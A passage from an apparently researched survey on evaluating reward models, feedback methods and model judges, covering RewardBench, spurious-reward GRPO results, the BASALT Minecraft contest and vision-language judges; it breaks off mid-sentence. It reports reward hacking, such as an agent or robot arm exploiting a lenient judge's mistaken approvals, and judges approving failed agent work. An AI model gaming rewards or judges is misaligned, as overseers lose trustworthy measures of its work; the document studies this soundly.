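Most of these methods depend on a reward model, and testing one by training a language model against it takes a lot of compute. A reward-model benchmark doesn't require this training. Each item has a prompt, one better answer and one or more worse ones. The reward model scores each answer separately and gets the item right if it scores the better answer highest.

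In 2024, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published *RewardBench*, the first widely used benchmark of this kind. Each item has two answers, so guessing scores 50% on average. Where the answers differ only subtly, there is a checkable reason to prefer one, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other. Its announcement lists four categories: ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

Scores on the benchmark came close to the maximum within about a year. A reward model called INF-ORM, released in 2024, scored 95.0, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). By July 2025, a model from the Chinese company Skywork had reached 97.8. At that level, a better method can score almost no higher, and errors in the benchmark's own labels may account for much of the remaining gap.

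Some of the rise came from overlap between training data and the test. An earlier Skywork training set shared prompts with RewardBench, and the company removed 4,957 pairs for the next version. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, was suspicious of the 97.8 score because the same model had also set records on six other benchmarks. The model was trained on 40 million pairs, most of them labelled by machine, whereas earlier models had used fewer than 100,000. Skywork didn't release the data, so nobody outside the company could check it for overlap.

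Wang checked indirectly, using JudgeBench, another test of this kind. It includes 154 multiple-choice items that tell the model to repeat its answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters, which have no bearing on whether an answer is correct. Four other Skywork models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 percentage points. The record-holder lost 13.6, falling from 80.5% to 66.9%, which put it below a sister model trained on 14 million fewer pairs. That drop is 21 answers, so the evidence is suggestive, and Wang doesn't claim it proves the company trained on the test.

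A high average can also hide a serious weakness. RM-Bench uses pairs in which the better answer may be shorter or more plainly formatted than the worse one, and it reports results by difficulty. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces the scores of an older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, which got 88.9% on the easy pairs and 42.1% on the hard ones, below the 50% expected from guessing. The same model had scored over 94 on RewardBench. RM-Bench has since become nearly saturated too, with a top score of 96%.

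### RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), from Ai2 and its partners, rebuilt the test as *RewardBench 2*, aiming for prompts that no reward model had seen. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are unreleased questions that people had typed into a chatbot and agreed to share. They also checked the prompts for overlap with 20 common tests of language models. Most items have one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% on these.

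| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model must recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The answer without factual errors |
| Precise instructions | 160 | The answer that obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Maths | 183 | The correct solution |
| Safety | 450 | The answer that complies or refuses appropriately |
| Focus | 495 | The answer that stays on the question |
| Ties | 102 | That several answers are equally right |

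In the Ties items, a question such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has many right answers. The reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one. It also gets credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones, because a model trained on its scores shouldn't learn to say "red" every time. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

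Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version. INF-ORM, for example, fell from 95.0 to 76.5. Part of the drop comes from the extra answers. A model that ranks any given pair correctly 95% of the time has to get three pairs right to pick the best of four answers, so if its mistakes were independent, it would succeed 0.95³, or 86%, of the time. Real mistakes cluster on hard prompts, so the extra answers probably explain less of the drop than this calculation implies, and the new prompts explain the rest. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two versions agreed less well for other developers' reward models than for the ones they had trained themselves, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the first version.

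The scores have been climbing again:

| System | How it judges | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM (70B) | Trained reward model | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General model, prompted | 79.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Trained reward model | 84.1 |
| Skill-RM (27B) | General model with an evaluation procedure | 85.0 |
| OpenRS (235B) | General model with written criteria | 90.7 |

*Skill-RM* (2026), published in June, reported the 85.0, but a larger version of the underlying model scored only 82.9 in the same paper. *Open Rubric System* (2026), published in February, reported the 90.7. That score isn't strictly comparable with the others because the paper compared answers two at a time, in both orders, and accepted a preference only if both orders agreed. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* database still lists the benchmark as unsaturated.

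OpenRS reached its score without training the judge at all. A general language model identifies how two answers differ, writes a list of criteria for that pair, and gives each criterion a weight w and a verdict v from −2 to 2. A program then combines them:

preference = Σ(w × v) / Σw

If the first answer is slightly better on accuracy (+1, weight 3) but much worse on style (−2, weight 1), the weighted average is (3 − 2) / 4 = 0.25, which favours the first answer.

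The team optimised only a written guide on how to choose criteria. A search program edited the guide and kept the changes that produced the best agreement with about 2,000 human judgements, which raised the score from 85.4 to 90.7. Even before the search, a general model using the expert-written guide scored higher than Skywork's trained reward model, which scored 84.1. The comparison is uneven because the general model has 235 billion parameters and Skywork's has 8 billion. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, OpenRS scored 75.1.

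Malik and colleagues measured the influence of the starting model more carefully, by training their own reward models on the same preferences. A reward model that started from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9, while one that started from the Instruct version, which Meta had already post-trained, scored 72.8. One built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 73.3. Changing the preference data had a smaller effect. When every reward model started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, Ai2's fine-tuned version of Llama, the best score ranged only from 63.5 to 68.2. On maths, small reward models built on Qwen beat ones built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, because Qwen is good at maths. Rankings on a leaderboard that mixes starting models therefore depend considerably on the foundation models underneath.

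### From benchmark score to trained model

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models, using 16 answers per prompt on seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills. Across the reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

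That figure depends on which model writes the answers. The team deliberately used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak model. When they tried stronger models, too many of the 16 answers were right, and the choice of reward model made less difference. The benchmark may predict less well as language models improve.

Wiliński and colleagues found a related problem. Given a random demonstration and a random model answer, their classifier ranked the two correctly 83% of the time for adult audiences and 91% for children. But when it picked the best of 16 answers from a single model, its pick beat another of the 16 in only 58.2% of decided comparisons. Answers by the same model to the same prompt resemble each other much more than they resemble an expert's. The NotYourRL team's reward model in BASALT had failed in a similar way.

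Reinforcement learning is harder to predict. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT against 17 different reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. These are five of the 17 runs:

| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
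| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Of the 17 reward models, the one in the last row had the highest benchmark score and the best result in best-of-16, but training against it improved the language model by less than half a point. The two other reward models built on Llama Instruct also did poorly, at 55.8 and 56.4. Changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't close the gap.

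Nine of the reward models started from Tulu models and learned from preferences on the same kind of prompts that PPO training used. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the language models trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best result came from the reward model with the second-lowest score. Only very bad reward models produced clearly worse language models. Three that scored between 6.1 and 42.0 led to language models that scored between 38.0 and 56.4, and the team had deliberately made some of these three bad by reversing the preferences.

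Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the language model should share a lineage. The two lineages they tested were closely related, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same pretrained Llama and differ only in their later training. They left out more distant families such as Qwen because a reward model that tokenizes text differently from the language model is awkward to use in PPO. So even a small difference in lineage can apparently cancel the benefit of a better benchmark score, though the evidence is three runs with one language model.

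It isn't clear why. The researchers found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text by the model they were built on, which might make a reward model a poor guide to a different model's answers. Best-of-N is also less demanding than PPO because it uses only the order of the scores, which is nearly all that the benchmark checks, while PPO also uses their size. If one reward model scores a good answer 2.0 and a bad one 1.9, and another scores them 2.0 and −2.0, both get the benchmark item right, but the first gives the language model very little to learn from. Razin and colleagues, whom Malik's group cites, found that the results of training depend on the variance of the scores as well as their accuracy. PPO also changes the language model as it goes, so the reward model soon has to score answers unlike any in the benchmark, including ones that exploit its mistakes.

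Other benchmarks have the same problem. On the original RewardBench, the three reward models built on Llama Instruct scored 88.6 to 89.3, higher than all nine Tulu-based models that worked well in PPO. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to have worse results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests personal preferences, and its ranking had a correlation of only 0.37 with the ranking after PPO. The correlations for the two alternatives were even lower.

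A benchmark that ranks reward models in isolation can thus screen out bad ones and help choose one for best-of-N. But it can't show which of two decent reward models will train a better language model, or which way of collecting feedback is better, unless both reward models start from the same foundation model and are used to train the same language model.

Testing that directly takes far more computation than running the benchmark. Each of Malik's PPO runs occupied 16 processors for two days, or 768 processor-hours, while scoring a reward model of the same size on RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes. As a compromise, Malik and colleagues suggest using the data and settings of the leaderboard's top-ranked model to train a new reward model, starting from the language model that will learn from it. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this takes 64 processor-hours for each pass through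 the data.

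## Does a high score still show that the feedback method worked?

If an agent starts from random weights, its score comes from its training on the task, apart from any hints in the game itself. A pretrained agent's score also depends on what the model could do before anyone gave it feedback. Contest entries may also include hand-written code, and some agents use more compute than others. Any of these differences could explain why one agent beats another, so a high score is weak evidence that the agent's method of learning from people is good.

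### Separating the ingredients

Researchers can measure what the feedback added by testing several copies of the same pretrained model on the same tasks:

| Copy | What people give it | What its score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Nothing | What the behavioural prior achieves alone |
| Prompted | A written instruction | How much a sentence can bring out |
| Cloned | Demonstrations | What imitation adds |
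| Trained further | Comparisons or corrections as well | What the feedback method adds |

Suppose these copies succeed in 20%, 35%, 50% and 55% of attempts. If a paper reported only the 55%, next to 5% for an agent trained from scratch, readers would credit the feedback method with a gain of 50 points, although it added only 5 (from 50% to 55%).

The fourth copy also trains for longer than the others, which can help by itself. A fifth copy can control for this by training for just as long on the same pairs of clips, but with the answers shuffled so that they no longer reflect what people preferred. If the fifth copy improves as much as the fourth, people's judgements weren't the reason the fourth improved.

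The gain from each type of feedback depends on the order in which the types are used. Comparisons might add a lot after 50 demonstrations but little after 5,000, because the 5,000 demonstrations would already have conveyed most of the same information.

### The BASALT scores as an example

The 2022 BASALT leaderboard has a few of these entries. It includes VPT cloned from the demonstrations (the baseline), KAIROS's agent, which also learned from preference comparisons, and GoUp's winning mix of VPT, image detectors and scripts. The random agent and the two human experts can serve as the ends of a scale:

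share = (agent's score − random agent's score) / (experts' mean score − random agent's score)

GoUp's average score was 0.73, the random agent's was −1.35 and the experts' mean was 2.30. GoUp therefore covered 2.08 / 3.65, or 57%, of the distance. These are the shares calculated from the scores that Milani and colleagues published:

| Entry | Average | Caves | Waterfalls | Animal pens | Houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
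| Baseline | 28% | 34% | 31% | 26% | 21% |
| KAIROS | 27% | 36% | 28% | 20% | 23% |
| GoUp | 57% | 52% | 72% | 39% | 65% |

(The text of the contest report gives GoUp's overall score as 2.09, which would make its share 94%. The 0.73 on the leaderboard is the one that matches the average of its four task scores.)

The one-point gap suggests that the preference method added nothing to cloning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the comparisons, because KAIROS also used a different imitation algorithm from the baseline.

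The shares are only illustrative, because TrueSkill is relative. It estimates how often judges would prefer one player to another, so 65% on the house task doesn't mean that GoUp built 65% of a house. The share also depends on the scores of the players at the two ends of the scale. If the experts had scored two points higher, GoUp's share would have been 37% with the same agent. And when one player wins nearly every match against another, as an expert does against a random agent, the results show that the gap is large but not how large.

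A more serious gap is that the leaderboard has no entry for VPT without task data. The baseline's 28% reflects both the prior and thousands of demonstrations, and we can't tell from these scores how much each contributed. The prior would account for 23 of the 28 points if VPT without task data had scored −0.50, but only 4 if it had scored −1.20. The demonstrations would account for the rest.

GoUp's lead is easier to trace, at least roughly. It was largest on the heavily scripted house task, at 44 points above the baseline. On the cave task, where the agent mainly had to walk and recognise what it saw, the lead was 18 points. The pattern doesn't fully hold, since GoUp led by only 13 points on the pen task despite having an animal detector for it.

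The detectors took a lot of human work. The team labelled 10,000 images for caves and holes, 4,000 for animals, 10,000 for flat ground and 1,750 for mountain tops, of which only 250 showed a mountain top. At one second per image that is about seven hours, and the real figure must be higher because someone also had to mark where the caves and animals were. These labels are a kind of human feedback, but they were used to teach the detectors what a cave looks like rather than which behaviour is better. The detectors also started from existing image-recognition networks, so GoUp's score depends on at least one prior besides VPT.

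### Should hand-written code count?

This dispute began before there were any results. When the organisers announced BASALT in 2021, a critic objected in an online discussion that entrants could use hand-written rewards and rules. The critic thought the contest would be more interesting if designers didn't know the task in advance, so that the agent had to learn it entirely from demonstrations or a description. They also thought that, with enough work, entrants could probably program an agent to make a waterfall without machine learning, but that this kind of success wouldn't carry over to harder tasks.

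One organiser replied that people who deploy a real system do know the task in advance, and that the contest shouldn't ban anything those people could realistically use. The organisers had already dropped a couple of candidate tasks that looked too easy to program. They predicted that hand-coded rules wouldn't be enough for the remaining four unless a team put in so much effort that learning from demonstrations would have been quicker.

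That prediction was only moderately accurate. Scripts helped GoUp win the contest, but it still scored far below the experts, so nobody solved the tasks by programming them.

The organisers' argument about realism is sound for someone choosing an agent to deploy. If scripts and 26,000 labelled images produce the better house, a practitioner should use them. But a researcher who wants to know whether comparisons work better than cloning learns almost nothing from GoUp's win. Scripts are also hard to reuse. GoUp's building routine would not help someone who wanted a bridge, whereas a team with a good method for learning from comparisons could collect new ones and train again.

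Banning such code also has drawbacks. An earlier series of Minecraft contests, where the goal was to obtain a diamond, had strict rules on methods. Milani and colleagues write that organisers then have to check compliance and keep explaining what is allowed. They preferred to allow everything, and recommended that future contests supply a wider range of starting programs to show what kind of solution the organisers have in mind.

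In the 2021 discussion, someone also asked whether researchers using BASALT as a benchmark would have to report how much task-specific feedback they had used. The organiser, speaking the year before VPT appeared, said probably not, because in the near future the vast majority of papers would use only that kind of feedback.

### Rewards that carry no information

Language model researchers have run something close to the shuffled-answer test in mathematics, where a program can supply the reward by checking the final answer. Their results concern automatic rewards, not human feedback, but both kinds of training raise the question of how much of a gain comes from the information in the reward.

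Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained several models with an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer gets a reward r of 1 or 0. The algorithm then calculates how each answer did compared with its group:

A = (r − mean reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If 4 of 16 answers get a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is +1.73 for those four and −0.58 for the other twelve. When a coin toss sets the rewards, right and wrong answers are equally likely to get a positive A.

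The researchers kept everything else fixed and changed only the rule for giving rewards. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It improved under every rule:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
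| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters as much gain as correct rewards. The wrong-answer rule used only training questions where the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded answers that matched that wrong answer.

Other models responded differently. Two versions of OLMo 2 made large gains only with correct rewards, while the scores of Llama models mostly stayed flat or fell with random or incorrect rewards.

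Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code, which it did in 65% of its answers even though it couldn't run the code and had to guess the output. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. With correct rewards, the share rose at first and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words, which suggests that the model was also learning something new.

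If training mostly brings out a habit, a prompt should produce much of the same gain. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python." raised its score by 15.0 points without training. The same sentence cut the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 36.8% to 15.2%. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes how even a prompt of meaningless, Latin-like placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as training on random rewards.

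### Disputes over the cause

Some of the gain may come from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including this one. Most of them reported much lower scores for the untrained model than those from its developers or standardised tests. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the chat template, a fixed layout of markers around each question, lowered the untrained Qwen models' scores. Without the template, untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B did about as well as the trained version.

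The scoring program can also inflate gains. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) tested four 7-billion-parameter models that other teams had trained with correct rewards, mostly on maths, on multiple-choice questions from other subjects. The average gain over the same models before this training was 22.5 points with public scoring programs, most of which look first for an answer in a box. It was 4.0 points when a program that also read answers in ordinary text scored the same outputs. The remaining 82% of the original gain came from a change in where the models wrote their answers. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained differently, almost none of the gain came from such a change.

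Wu and colleagues attribute most of the effect on MATH-500 to memorization. When they showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama. It could not do this for any of the problems published after its release. The team then trained on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards raised scores steadily, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, a 2026 paper on the same Qwen models, also argues that training with spurious rewards brings out memorized answers.

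Shao and colleagues had suggested a different mechanism, called clipping, which limits how much each round of GRPO training can change a word's probability, usually to 20% of its current value. A word with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. For a word at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so clipping doesn't restrict its rise. Over many random updates, the words a model already favours could therefore become more probable.

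But Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping. They calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They think the effect depends on how strong the model already is, because a model that mostly gives right answers has few wrong ones for random rewards to reinforce. To support this, they trained a stronger version of Llama on random rewards, and its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the unclipped training became unstable. They also took this as evidence against the memory explanation, though they say the models it was built from had also seen MATH-500 problems.

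*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested both explanations on synthetic arithmetic, using versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its original training. One version from a late stage of that training solved 13.5% of the problems, and training it further with random rewards added 26.8 points on average across eight runs. Memorised answers can't easily explain this gain, because the problems were newly generated. But the effect was erratic. Four of the eight runs accounted for most of the gain, and only three of the twelve versions from that late stage gained more than 10 points on average.

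The team then gave two versions of OLMo the same stored answers with the same random rewards, so both had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance. The later version still gained more, by 4.5 points against 0.6 with one set of answers and 13.7 against 2.9 with the other. This illustrates the attribution problem unusually clearly, because the feedback was the same and only the prior differed.

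In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs still improved from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed it, no run got above 23%. They suggest that the model may be learning either to combine its existing knowledge or just to produce answers more reliably.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats the cause as an open question because the competing studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. Whatever the cause, a gain on one model family can't show that a reward was informative. *Spurious Rewards* now recommends routinely running a control with random or incorrect rewards.

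### When feedback makes a visible difference

A strong prior can hide the difference between two feedback methods on one benchmark and not on another. It makes MATH-500 largely obsolete for testing feedback methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, since a researcher could test a method that conveys no information and still report a gain of 20 points. The same model is more useful on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems written after its training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, while the other reward rules changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

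A weak prior can also make correct feedback look no better than random feedback. When Mao and colleagues started from a very early version of OLMo 2, correct rewards raised the score by 0.4 points on average and random rewards by 0.5. They also started from the version at the end of the main stage of pretraining. It still solved only 2.5% of the problems before training with rewards, but correct rewards added 79.5 points and random rewards added 4.3.

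Part of the reason is exploration. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, only 1.6% of groups of 16 answers contain a correct one, compared with 33% if it solves the problem once in 40 tries. Human comparisons can have the same problem, which may be one reason BASALT's judges called so many draws in 2021, before entrants had VPT.

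Researchers need to test a model before training to work out what the feedback added, but that first score is a poor guide to how much the model will learn from feedback. Two versions of OLMo 2 both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems before training. With the same correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

In BASALT, the answer probably differs by task. VPT's pretrained behavior might be enough to find some caves, but it wasn't enough to build a convincing house. If neither of two attempts produces a house, people's comparisons can teach the agent very little about the village's style. The near-tie between KAIROS and the baseline on the house task is therefore weak evidence against learning from comparisons.

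## Can a model replace the human judge?

BASALT's designers used human judges partly because an automatic judge could have defeated the purpose of the contest. Any program that scores attempts can also serve as a reward function, so an agent could be trained on it to get a high score without any human feedback on the task.

The organisers could have avoided this by scoring agents with a program that read the simulator's hidden state, which entrants couldn't access. One organiser said in an online discussion that they had considered tasks that could be scored this way but hadn't thought of any they liked as much.

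Human verdicts can also train an agent, but those in BEDD cost about $5 each. An agent therefore has to learn from few of them, and a contest can reward teams that use them well. If a verdict costs almost nothing, there is much less reason to learn efficiently.

In 2021, Shah and colleagues called human judging an "unavoidable evil" for tasks without a formal specification, but vision-language models may offer an alternative. A researcher can give such a model the video and the same paragraph of English the human judges read, without defining a good house in code. As with a reward function, though, anyone who can run the judge can also train against it.

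In 2023, Milani and colleagues proposed adding automated evaluation to the BASALT benchmark to give researchers quick feedback while they developed an agent. People would still do the final evaluation. The team hoped others would use BEDD's human verdicts to build automated judges.

Milani and colleagues also suggested simpler measures to watch during training, such as the number of right-clicks, which roughly matches the number of blocks a player places. People make around 180 right-clicks when building a house. An agent that makes none probably hasn't built anything. But an agent rewarded for right-clicks could just keep clicking, so they warned against training on these measures.

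### The judge in Minecraft Universe

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MCU*, went further and made a model the benchmark's main judge. MCU stands for Minecraft Universe, a collection of 3,452 basic tasks that researchers can combine into longer ones. GPT-4o scores each attempt as follows:

1. It reads the task and writes criteria for six dimensions: task progress, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, recognition of errors, and creativity.
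2. A program takes one frame in every 30 from the video. Minecraft runs at 20 frames a second here, so this gives one picture every 1.5 seconds.
3. GPT-4o receives the pictures and the criteria, looks for evidence on each dimension, and explains what it found.
4. It gives each dimension one of five grades, from very poor (0) to excellent (1).

In early tests, GPT-4o judged less well without the criteria. Sampling the video keeps the cost down, although a full 12-minute attempt at BASALT's house task would still produce 480 pictures. The judge can also miss anything that happens between two pictures.

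To validate the judge, the team collected 500 recordings of agents and people on 60 tasks, and had 20 expert Minecraft players annotate samples from them for an hour each. In one test, the players watched two attempts at the same task and chose the better one. The automated judge's choice was whichever attempt it had scored higher. The team compared it with MineCLIP, the model that STEVE-1 uses to match text with video:

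| Judge | Survival | Building | Crafting | Mining | Exploring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP | 11 | 45 | 44 | 73 | 0 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o with criteria | 100 | 85 | 62 | 73 | 100 | 84.0 |

These are F1 scores, which combine the share of a judge's picks that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. A perfect judge scores 100. GPT-4o did worst on crafting, where the result can depend on small details on the screen.

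The paper's headline figure is higher, at 91.5. It averages the F1 scores for the six dimensions, which range from 84 for task progress to 100 for creativity. The 84 is more relevant for someone who wants to know which agent did the task better.

Both figures also leave out the hardest cases. The players could call two attempts tied or both bad, but the team discarded those pairs and kept only the 236 with a clear winner. In the 2022 BASALT contest, 28% to 44% of comparisons were draws, depending on the task. Suppose 40 of 100 comparisons are draws, and a judge that always picks a winner is right on 84% of the other 60. It would agree with people on only about 50 of the 100.

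In a second test, which didn't depend on clear winners, the players rated single attempts, and the team calculated the correlation between their 227 ratings and GPT-4o's. It was 0.78 for task progress, compared with 0.83 between players, and 0.63 for creativity, compared with 0.69 between players. GPT-4o's ratings therefore matched a player's almost as closely as another player's did. But creativity had the lowest correlation of the six dimensions, even though GPT-4o had a perfect score for it on the clear winners.

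On a sample of 30 recordings, the automated judge was 8.1 times cheaper and 4.8 times faster than people. At that ratio, BEDD's verdicts would have cost about $1,800 instead of $14,849.

### Ranking agents with an unreliable judge

An experiment in *Creative Agents* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) is closer to BASALT's house task. Four agents made Minecraft buildings from 20 instructions, such as "a huge Minecraft volcano built of ice". GPT-4V compared screenshots of the results, as did 49 people. GPT-4V agreed with the majority of people on 62.5% of pairs, while chance would give about 50%. When it instead scored each building separately, its overall scores put 67% of pairs in the same order as people's scores did.

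GPT-4V still ranked the agents almost as people did. By average score, it put the same agents first and second and swapped only the last two, whose scores were close.

A judge can get many comparisons wrong and still rank agents well, because random mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose a judge prefers the better of two agents in 62.5% of comparisons, and its mistakes are independent. After 25 comparisons, there is about a 90% chance that most of its verdicts favour the better agent. After 101, the chance is over 99%. A model can supply extra verdicts cheaply, which gives it an advantage over a small panel of people, but extra verdicts don't help if the model keeps making the same mistake.

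Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, found a mistake of this kind in every model they tested. They collected about 1,300 attempts by agents at web and desktop tasks, and checked the models' verdicts against the benchmarks' own scoring programs, some of which they had corrected. The models too often approved of what the agent had done, which the team calls agreement bias. These are four of the judges:

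| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 86% | 78% |

In one example, an agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searched for the product, put the first result in the basket and stopped. The model judge marked this as a success, although the agent hadn't compared prices or paid. Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict barely helped, because it usually repeated the mistake.

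The effect on a ranking depends on whether the judge is equally lenient with every agent. Let s be an agent's real success rate, a the share of successes the judge accepts, and r the share of failures it rejects. Then:

measured success rate = a × s + (1 − r) × (1 − s)

With Gemini 2.5 Flash's figures, an agent that succeeds 20% of the time appears to succeed 55% of the time, and one that succeeds 50% of the time appears to succeed 70% of the time. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 15, but the ranking is still correct. The ranking can be wrong if the judge rejects one agent's failures more often than another's. Suppose one agent succeeds in 40% of attempts and fails in obvious ways, so the judge rejects 75% of its failures. Another succeeds in only 30%, but its failures look convincing and the judge rejects 45% of them. If the judge accepts 94% of both agents' successes, the first appears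 to succeed 53% of the time and the second 67%.

Andrade and colleagues found that model judges are more lenient toward stronger agents. They reduced this bias by splitting the judgement into two steps. The model first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a good attempt would involve. Then it judges the whole attempt against that description. The share of failures rejected rose from 55% to 76% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 78% to 87% for GPT-5, though both accepted slightly fewer successes. In MCU, GPT-4o writes criteria before it sees the video, which may help for the same reason.

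### What model judges miss

Some model judges are too strict. In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built matched pairs of attempts in simple grid worlds. They recorded a success, changed the world slightly so that the same actions would fail, and replayed them. A reliable judge accepts the first attempt and rejects the second. GPT-5.4 got both verdicts right on 32% of the 432 pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 9%. Tossing a coin for each verdict would give 25%. Claude did worse than that because it rejected nearly everything. In a smaller test, it rejected 92% of failures but accepted only 25% of successes.

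Much of the difficulty was in reading the images. When GPT-5.4 received the state of the grid world as data instead of images, its score on 98 pairs rose from 47% to 77%. The arrangement of the images may matter too. GPT-4o accepted 28% of successes when the frames were combined into one image and 78% when they were sent separately, although the prompt wording also differed.

*BrowserArena* (2025) found a similar weakness on 25 web tasks where judges could call a tie. GPT-4o agreed with people 68% of the time when it had both a text log and an animation of the agent's screen, 79% with the log alone, and 48% with the animation alone. A web agent leaves a readable log of what it did, but a Minecraft agent's log is mostly key presses, so a judge has to rely on the video.

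Newer judges do better on agents that operate ordinary software. In *EVIDENT* (2026), three models matched human labels on 88% to 92% of 126 attempts. Agreement was lowest on tasks that depended on visual details such as icons and layout. *iOSWorld* (2026), which tests phone agents, found that a judge given the whole attempt agreed with people better than one that judged each step separately. The step-by-step judge was too lenient.

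Overall agreement can hide a weakness on one part of the task. BASALT's village tasks ask the agent not to damage the village, and model judges seem to be poor at noticing such damage. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several model judges on 292 attempts by web agents. They detected when an agent was repeating itself well, with F1 scores of 84 to 90, but the general-purpose models scored only 27 to 34 on unintended side effects. These judges saw screenshots only as text, and just 19 attempts had side effects, so the figures are rough. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists other biases to test for, including a preference for longer attempts and a failure to notice when an agent gives a tool the wrong values.

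A model judge is good enough for a first ranking when the agents differ a lot and the result is easy to see, as in finding a cave or collecting wood. There is less reason to trust it to rank closely matched agents or to judge whether a house suits its village. Researchers could test this by running a model judge on BEDD's recordings, keeping the draws, and comparing its ranking of the 17 players with the human one.

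### Training against the judge

MCU's software already lets researchers use the judge's scores as rewards. But the judge's validation used attempts by people and by agents that hadn't been trained on those scores. An agent that trains on them will produce different attempts, because it learns to do more of whatever the judge scores highly, including anything scored highly by mistake.

False approvals do the most damage early in training, when successes are rare. If an agent succeeds once in 100 attempts, and the judge approves 94% of successes and 45% of failures, then in 10,000 attempts the agent earns about 94 rewards for successes and 4,455 for failures. Only 2% of its rewards are for successes. Even if the judge approved just 5% of failures, that share would only rise to 16%. Random false approvals would mostly slow learning down, but if the judge approves whenever a robot's hand is near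 the object, the robot learns to put its hand there.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to fit a nut in place, using only a vision-language model's verdicts of success or failure as the reward. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. The model often reported success too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the nut.

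The team's remedy was to improve the judge's instructions before training the robot. They took between 3 and 10 demonstrations, with labels marking the moments when the task was complete, and cut each one into clips that stopped at different points. A second model then rewrote the instructions up to 100 times, keeping a new version only if it improved this score on the clips:

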